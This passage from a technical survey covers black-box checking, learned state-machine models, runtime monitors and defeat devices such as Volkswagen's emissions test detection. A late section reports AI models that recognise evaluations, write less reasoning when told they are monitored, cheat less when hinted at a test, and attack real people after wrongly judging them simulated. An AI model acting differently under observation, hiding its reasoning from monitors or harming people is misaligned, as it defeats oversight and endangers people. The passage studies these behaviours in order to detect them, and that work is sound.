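Black-box checking tests requirements on each intermediate model as well as the final one, whereas many studies check them only after the learner has finished. Pellen and colleagues evaluated the method on 77 benchmark models of communication protocols and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when only the final model was checked. On a set of industrial problems from the 2019 RERS challenge, it found 94% of the safety requirement violations, even though the learner could not always complete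 the model.

This is good evidence that testers do not need a complete model to find faults. But the 94% is probably too optimistic for an unknown system, because the benchmark systems were simulations of models that earlier studies had learned. If a learner missed a hidden rule in the original device, the benchmark lacks that rule, so nobody could count violations of it as missed.

With physical systems, step 4 takes most of the time because every conformance test needs a real run or a simulation. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) reduces the number of these tests by also checking a stricter requirement. For example, if a drone must land within 60 seconds of a warning, the model checker might look for runs in which the model takes more than 30. The testers replay such a run on the system. If the system lands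 sooner than the model predicted, they can use the run to correct the model without searching for a counterexample through conformance tests. If the system also takes more than 30 seconds, that shows only that it violates the stricter requirement. On a simulated automatic transmission, this method made black-box checking up to 66% faster.

Requirements often mention conditions that are not inputs or outputs, such as whether a user has logged in. Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, handle these conditions with a table of which input and output make each one true or false. In an example with a protected file, "authenticated" becomes true when the system accepts the user's credentials and false when it rejects them. A program adds these labels to the learned model so that the model checker can look for a way to read the file without authentication.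 Marksteiner and colleagues applied the method to closed implementations of two protocols, one for contactless chips and one for diagnosing faults in vehicles. They designed the procedure so that testers replay any violation on the live system and return any mismatch with the model to the learner.

The labels can also be wrong. If the table marks a user as authenticated too early, the model checker may miss a real violation. Replaying runs would not reveal the mistake, because testers replay only the violations that the model checker reports.

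### Verdicts from recorded runs

Replaying a violation requires control over the system's inputs, which passive learners may not have. Runs can also be slow. For example, each of the intrusion detector's learning runs covered 256 minutes of traffic. MELA, the method by Ayoughi and colleagues, therefore checks violations against the runs it has already recorded.

Most requirements have the form "whenever the trigger occurs, a certain response must follow". A requirement holds *vacuously* if its trigger never occurs. For example, a driver who never meets a red light vacuously satisfies the requirement to stop at red lights. MELA checks each requirement on the learned model and, if the requirement fails there, on the prefix tree, which contains only the recorded runs.

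| Result on the learned model | Result on the recorded runs | MELA's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Holds, and the trigger can occur | Not needed | Satisfied |
| Holds, but the trigger cannot occur | Not needed | Vacuously satisfied |
| Fails | Fails | Violated |
| Fails | Holds, and the trigger occurs | Satisfied |
| Fails | Holds, but the trigger never occurs | Vacuously satisfied |

The last two rows account for behaviour that state merging adds but nobody has observed. If only the merged model violates the requirement, MELA attributes the violation to merging and dismisses it. A "violated" verdict therefore rests on at least one recorded run, and is reliable as long as the conversion to symbols preserved the relevant details.

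A "satisfied" verdict can be much weaker. Suppose that a take-off command must never make the drone climb while it is returning. The two-state model predicts a climb, but none of the three recordings from the passive-learning example contains a take-off command during a return, so the verdict is "vacuously satisfied".

Adding t, b, t as a fourth recording gives the model a third state, but the model still predicts a climb on the next take-off command. The recorded runs contain the trigger once, with a correct response, so the verdict changes to "satisfied". Yet a drone with the planted rule for $j = 2$, which does climb on the second command, would have produced the same four recordings and the same verdict. Under black-box checking, the testers would replay t, b, t, t and learn from that single flight which drone they had.

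Ayoughi and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the recorded runs. For behaviour beyond them, they rely on the model's accuracy on unseen runs. Anyone who can control the system should use each violation that MELA dismisses to choose a further test.

Vacuous verdicts also need a follow-up, because either the recordings may be too limited or the system may never let the trigger occur. Ayoughi and colleagues give the example of a requirement about what the intrusion detector does when it is in its "Safe" state during heavy attack traffic. The simulator may never have produced this situation, in which case the testers should improve the simulator, or the detector may always leave "Safe" before the traffic becomes heavy. An expert on the system can sometimes tell which explanation is correct. For one type of attack, the recordings never included the "Tending Warning" and "Tending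 Alert" states, and the expert confirmed that the detector cannot enter them under that attack.

### Monitoring and software updates

Testing can continue after the system goes into service. Pellen and colleagues extend black-box checking with a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares every observed output with the requirement and immediately reports any violation. They use it during learning, but the same kind of program could check a system in operation.

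A second monitor could run the learned model alongside the system, give both the same inputs, and report any difference in their outputs, including behaviour that no requirement covers. If the drone with $j = 3$ obeyed its third take-off command in service, both monitors would raise an alarm. If it gave "none" instead of "refuse", only the model-based monitor would. Each alarm from the model-based monitor also gives the learner a counterexample.

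The model-based monitor has to track the system's state, so it must either start at a reset or observe enough outputs to infer the state. It must also receive every input. If a safety pilot has a separate controller that the monitor cannot observe, a correct response to that controller will look like an error. An AI agent may take an unexpected action by chance, so a monitor has to compare how often actions occur over many runs.

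An alarm sounds only after the unexpected behaviour has begun. This is enough for an investigator, but an operator also needs a safe response, such as switching to a simpler controller. Months of operation without an alarm are still useful evidence, because the runs come from real use. The sampling limits above apply here too, although 300 flights by one operator on one route are not 300 independent samples of how everyone uses the drone.

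A software update puts much of this evidence in doubt. The learned model describes the version the testers ran, and the new version may differ in ways that aren't in the release notes. The 299 successful runs on the old version do not count towards a limit on the new version's failure rate. Testers should record the exact software version, settings and hardware with every model and test result.

The quickest check after an update is to rerun the old test suite and every counterexample found so far. A changed output shows that the behaviour has changed. If no output changes, the guarantee is the same as before. For example, an update that introduced the take-off rule with $j = 3$ would still pass all 12 tests for $k = 0$.

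Testers can then learn a new model, using the old one as the first hypothesis to save queries. They can check whether the two models are equivalent, as in the study of the radiology software, and replay any difference on the new version and, if it is still available, on the old one. They also need to repeat the steps that produced the symbols, because an update can change a threshold such as the charge at which the drone turns back.

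Some systems change without a version number that users can see, especially when the software runs on the supplier's servers. For these systems, testers can repeat a small fixed set of tests at regular intervals and relearn the model when an answer changes.

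## What a result on the reference says about the opaque system

No test campaign on an opaque system covers every input sequence. Anyone who trusts the learned model beyond the tests is therefore also relying on the method's success on the reference system. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovered the reference machine.
2. The opaque system resembles the reference system in the respects on which the method depends.
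3. So the method probably recovered the opaque system's machine as well.

### Checking the premises

The argument needs a learning method that works reliably, so premise 1 is not settled when the pair check finds one learned model equivalent to the reference machine. With 1,500 random tests of seven inputs, a learner has about a 50% chance of finding the drone's planted rule for $j = 5$. A single success could therefore come from a method that fails half the time, and only repeated attempts would reveal the failure rate.

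Testers also have to be able to use the method on the opaque system. In the printer study, the method an outsider could have used missed the start-up rule, so premise 1 was false for that method.

Testers can verify part of premise 2 from outside by measuring how long each system takes to respond and checking whether the same inputs after a reset always give the same outputs. But the method also depends on how many states the system has, how many inputs it takes to reach them, and whether any timer runs longer than the longest test. Moore's result shows that no observation from outside can set an upper limit on the number of states. To confirm that the method can reach every state, testers would already have to know the machine they are trying to learn.

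Comparing the two learned models instead can mislead, because they can match when the method has missed a difference between the systems, as with the rival drone in the first section. Finding three states in both the reference drone and the opaque drone is therefore not enough to show that the drones are alike.

Premise 2 requires only that the opaque system be among those on which the method works, not that it behave like the reference. An opaque drone with five modes may be as easy to learn as a reference drone with three. However, one reference provides only one example of a system on which the method works.

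### What a track record is worth

Several references give a better idea of that range. The previous section's calculation for random runs also works for systems, if the method's results on them are independent. After $n$ successes in a row, the lower bound $p$ on the method's success rate, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Success rate is at least (95% confidence) |
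|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A more general calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, also handles records with failures. For nine successes in ten, its lower bound is 61%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the interval for a different purpose, described below.

These bounds describe a population of systems, so the 74% applies to the opaque system only if that system and the ten references were all drawn at random from the same population. Ten releases of one autopilot would not count as ten separate draws, because they share most of their code.

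Researchers choose reference systems for practical reasons rather than at random. Ataiefard and colleagues chose the Paparazzi autopilot over newer open-source ones partly because its tools made flight logs easy to generate and its developers were helpful. They could study MicroPilot because its maker was a partner in the project. Selvaraj and colleagues picked a lane-change module whose code they already knew. These reasons are sensible, but they favour systems that are small, well documented and easy to run.

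Open systems can also differ from commercial ones in how people build them. Ataiefard and colleagues suggest that Paparazzi may have lacked tests of whole flights because it does not face the strict certification that commercial systems do.

Many public benchmark machines are also biased because they are learned models. A perfect score on them shows only that a method can find what earlier methods found.

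Unreported failures make a record look better than it is. If a team tried 15 references and published only the ten successes, readers would calculate a lower bound of 74%, but the full record supports only 42%. Even if there were no unreported failures, the 74% bound would fall if the opaque system might come from a different population. The share of opaque systems that are like the references is unknown, but if it were half, and nothing were known about the rest, the guaranteed success rate for a randomly chosen opaque system would be 37%.

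### Carrying a trained network from one autopilot to another

Ataiefard and colleagues tested directly how much carries over between two autopilots. They took the neural network they had trained on MicroPilot and kept all but the last two layers, which assign the states, fixed. They then retrained those two layers on five labelled Paparazzi flights, less than 2% of the data, and tested the network on the rest. They repeated this with different sets of five flights and averaged the results.

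The control was a network with all layers trained from scratch on the same five flights. The last column of the table below compares the transferred network with one trained on the full Paparazzi training set.

| F1 score on Paparazzi | Transferred, five flights | From scratch, five flights | Full training set | Share of full score that transfer reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 74% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
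| Changes, within 5 seconds | 74% | 62% | 94% | 79% |
| Changes, within 3 seconds | 58% | 46% | 87% | 66% |
| Changes, within 1 second | 27% | 21% | 48% | 55% |

The 90% is weaker evidence that the two autopilots are alike than it seems, because the control reached 87% of the full score without using MicroPilot. Reusing the layers added only three percentage points for states but up to 13 for the timing of state changes, so some of what the network had learned about timing did carry over.

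The transferred network was worse at detecting changes than the best standard algorithm at all three tolerances. That algorithm needs no labelled flights for training, although the researchers used labels to find its best settings. But the transferred network identified states better than the decision tree trained on the full training set.

The control's 71% is also oddly high, since the network had scored only 66% with the full training set before the team adjusted its settings. The two experiments must have differed in more than the number of flights. If the team chose the settings for the five-flight networks using hundreds of labelled flights, the method needs far more than five labelled flights.

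This experiment transferred a trained network from one system to the other. In the argument above, testers instead run the method afresh on the opaque system, and only their confidence in the method comes from the reference system. The experiment is still relevant because it shows how much two products for the same task can differ, but it covers only one pair.

### Why labels are a problem when nobody can see the states

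Someone labelling five Paparazzi flights would have to find and name roughly 110 state changes. Ataiefard and colleagues took their labels from the simulator, but they argue that an expert could do the labelling in practice, because developers and testers routinely work out a system's state from its logs. Those developers and testers usually know the system, however, and Ataiefard and colleagues also point out that some autopilot states have no obvious meaning and that take-off may consist of several states that a non-expert couldn't name separately.

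An outsider can give states different labels only if they look different from outside. Suppose the opaque drone has the planted rule with $j = 3$. It then has three returning states, but flies the same way in all of them. An expert would label all three "returning", and a network trained on these labels would learn to treat them as one state. If the same expert also labelled the test flights, the network could get a perfect score.

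Retraining the last two layers and measuring how well the network works on the new system both require labels. If an outsider provides the labels, both steps miss the states that a search for hidden behaviour is supposed to find.

### Testing a guarantee in a new environment

Peper and colleagues studied a related problem, how to use a system in one environment after verifying it in another. Their systems estimate their own position, or that of a target, from a camera or another sensor, and the estimate can be wrong. The researchers treat this estimation as a black box but assume they know the controller and the physics of motion.

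They divide the space of possible positions into tiles, place the system in each tile many times and record its estimates. For each tile, they use Clopper-Pearson intervals to calculate a range for the true probability of each estimate. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, which here works like a state machine whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. A model checker then finds the lowest probability, within those ranges, that the system will satisfy a requirement such as reaching a target without a collision.

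To validate this model in a new environment, the researchers record new runs there. For each tile, they start by treating all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely, and update this belief with the new estimates. They then draw random samples from the updated belief and count how many fall within the model's ranges. This gives a guarantee with two levels:

$$\Pr\big[\Pr(\text{a run satisfies the requirement}) \geq 1 - \beta\big] \geq 1 - \gamma$$

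Here $1 - \beta$ is the worst-case probability from the model checker, and $1 - \gamma$ is the confidence that the model still applies. If the environment has changed a lot, this confidence falls, and the user knows not to rely on the guarantee.

Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence in four sets of runs was between 65% and 78%. They then created ten other environments by adding a constant error to the estimates. The agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs in these environments, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

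That is a clean separation, but the ten changes were drastic. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not establish whether environments with such errors still fitted the model. A user would most want an answer in these borderline cases. A confidence of 65% to 78% is also low for an unchanged environment.

The overall confidence is also the median across tiles, so it can hide a local failure. If a similar check on the drone gave 95% for G, 90% for F and zero for R, the median would be 90%. Peper and colleagues also consider taking the lowest value, which would be zero here, but they prefer the median because a tile with few new observations can score very low even if nothing is wrong there.

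The guarantee also depends heavily on the abstraction. For the same agent and requirement, the guaranteed probability of success was about 4% with tiles one unit wide and more than 99.9% with tiles half as wide. A low guaranteed probability may therefore be due more to the tiles than to the agent.

Researchers could adapt this method to test part of premise 2 by building the model from the reference system's runs and calculating how well the opaque system's runs fit it. Position is easier to check than an internal mode because someone with tracking equipment can measure it from outside. But the comparison would cover only situations that occur in the recorded runs, which would probably not include the rival drone's five take-off commands in a row.

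### When the system recognises the test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, that behaved differently during tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, their software detected official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

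In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the mechanism from the engine-control software and from technical documents circulated by car-tuning enthusiasts. If temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range when the engine started, the software initially treated the drive as a test. Official tests follow a published speed profile, so anyone can calculate how far a car should have travelled at each moment. The software stored up to seven pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on this distance, and several pairs closely matched real tests. Once the car's distance had been outside the limits of every pair at least once, the software switched to its road settings. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering angle.

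A model learned from official test runs could predict further official tests perfectly without capturing any of the settings the car uses on the road. Collecting more of the same runs would not have helped. Contag and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to discover a defeat device during a black-box test.

That is true of the official tests, but the road settings were easier to find than the combination to a lock. Almost any journey that departed from the published profiles would have activated them. An active learner that chose its own speeds and measured emissions could have found the difference, at least until the maker added conditions that the learner's inputs did not cover. For example, a learner that could not turn the steering wheel would never find a mode that depended only on steering.

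Simpler tricks are also possible. Contag and colleagues found a timer in the software of a Fiat 500X that, 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, made the car begin cleaning its nitrogen-oxide catalyst less often. They regard this as a defeat device, although Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesel vehicles had no mechanism for detecting tests. In the early 1990s, when official tests were run with the air conditioning off, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture and exceeded carbon monoxide limits when it was on.

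Shared code gives premise 2 less support than one might expect. Bosch made the control unit in both the Volkswagen and Fiat vehicles, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of its code. The carmakers set numerical constants. In six software versions for the Volkswagen Amarok, the test-detection logic was present but deactivated. Anyone using one of these versions as a reference would have learned little about what the same code did with other constants.

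### AI models that suspect an evaluation

An AI model can recognise a test without anyone having written code for this purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when testers told them a monitor was watching.

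A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. Only a lack of invariance makes test results misleading. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, a measurement no outsider could have made. As cheema objects, we cannot tell from this figure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

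Outsiders can, however, hint to a model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For its predecessor, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

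A state-machine learner treats a hint that the system is being tested as one more input symbol. If adding the hint changes the outputs, the system is not invariant to it. If the outputs stay the same, either the system ignores such hints or it had already recognised the test without one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity. Newer models had behaved better in tests than Mythos 5, and AISI and Anthropic disagreed on whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the evaluation. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests, so more tests of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement.

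A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

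### How to strengthen the inference

Ten references that differ in ways likely to affect the method's accuracy are more useful than ten similar ones. Researchers could include systems with 3, 30 and 300 states, with and without timers, from several makers, and report where the method starts to fail. If it failed on every reference with a timer longer than a minute, testers would know to ask the opaque system's maker whether that system has such a timer.

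Researchers could also choose closed products at random, learn a model of each, and only then ask the makers to let an examiner compare the model with the code. This would bring the sample closer to random, but refusals would still bias the result, since makers with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

Planted behaviours show how much it means when a method finds nothing. If testers believe beforehand that the opaque system has a hidden rule with probability $h$, and the method finds a share $d$ of such rules when researchers plant them in references, then

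$$\Pr(\text{hidden rule} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}$$

Suppose $h$ is 20%. If the method finds 30% of planted rules, finding nothing in the opaque system lowers that probability only to 15%. If it finds 95%, the probability falls to about 1%. The 20% is a judgement, and the calculation assumes that planted rules are as hard to find as real ones, but it shows why a method's detection rate matters more than the number of easy references it has passed.

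Researchers can also build the reference system to behave differently when it detects a test. For example, they could make the reference drone obey the third take-off command only if commands arrive at irregular intervals, as they would from a human operator. A learner that sends its inputs at a fixed rate would miss the rule, which would show that its tests are too easy to tell apart from real use.

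Operational data avoids this problem because it is recorded while the system is in real use. European authorities investigated Fiat Chrysler after road measurements showed significantly higher emissions than the official tests, according to Contag and colleagues. A difference between test and road data can have innocent causes, such as weather or load, so the comparison needs similar conditions. Operational data also won't reveal how the system responds to inputs it has not yet received in service.

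Partial access under a confidentiality agreement can do more than any of these. For example, if an examiner could confirm only that the opaque drone has at most five states, the 120-test suite from the previous section would prove the three-state model correct, provided that the drone is deterministic and its resets work. An examiner with full access could run the pair check on the real machine and publish only the result.

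The examiner would have to confirm that the inspected code is the version customers use, and read the logic itself rather than rely on names, which can mislead. Bosch's documents, for example, call Volkswagen's test detection the "acoustic condition". Access helps less with an AI model because there may be no readable rule to find, only internal activity to interpret.

### When an analogy is good enough

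One could object that this standard is unreasonable, since engineers routinely reason from one system to another. For example, they test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, or approve a production line after testing a few cars. Ataiefard and colleagues note that software testers do the same when they test a program against an older version or a similar product.

The objection is right that nobody should demand certainty. But a wind tunnel works because engineers know which quantities have to match, can measure them on both the model and the aircraft, and can expect a small mismatch to cause a small error. That last condition often fails for software, because changing one constant can switch a whole mode on or off. Software, unlike a wing, can also change its behaviour because it is being tested.

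The analogy between the reference and the opaque system is strongest when the two share code and settings, the maker gains nothing by disguising the opaque system's behaviour, and the question is about common inputs. An integrator who wants to know how a component responds to ordinary commands can reasonably rely on the analogy, especially if mistakes would show up quickly and do little harm. A regulator who needs to know that a dangerous response does not exist should not rely on it, because rare responses are the most likely to differ unnoticed between two similar systems.

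### Which claims need inside access

The table separates what outsiders can establish about an opaque system from what requires its maker's cooperation.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Possible without inside access to the opaque system? |
|---|---|---|
| The method recovers the reference machine | Exact comparison after repeated blind attempts | Yes |
| The method finds hidden behaviour of a given depth | Detection rates for behaviour planted in references | Yes, for the references |
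| The method usually works on closed systems of this kind | Results, including failures, on a random sample of such systems | No, because makers must open the systems in the sample |
| The two systems have similar response times and resets | The same measurements on both | Yes |
| The opaque system has at most a given number of states | Code or design documents | No |
| The learned model of the opaque system is wrong | One counterexample, replayed on the system | Yes |
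| The learned model is right in at least 99% of a given kind of run | 299 random runs of that kind without a mismatch | Yes, if the system behaves the same outside tests |
| The system behaves differently in tests and in service | Test and operational data from similar conditions | Yes |
| The system never behaves differently in service | Inspection of the logic that could recognise a test | No |
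| The learned model is equivalent to the opaque system | Exact comparison with its true machine, or a complete test suite with a confirmed limit on its states | No |
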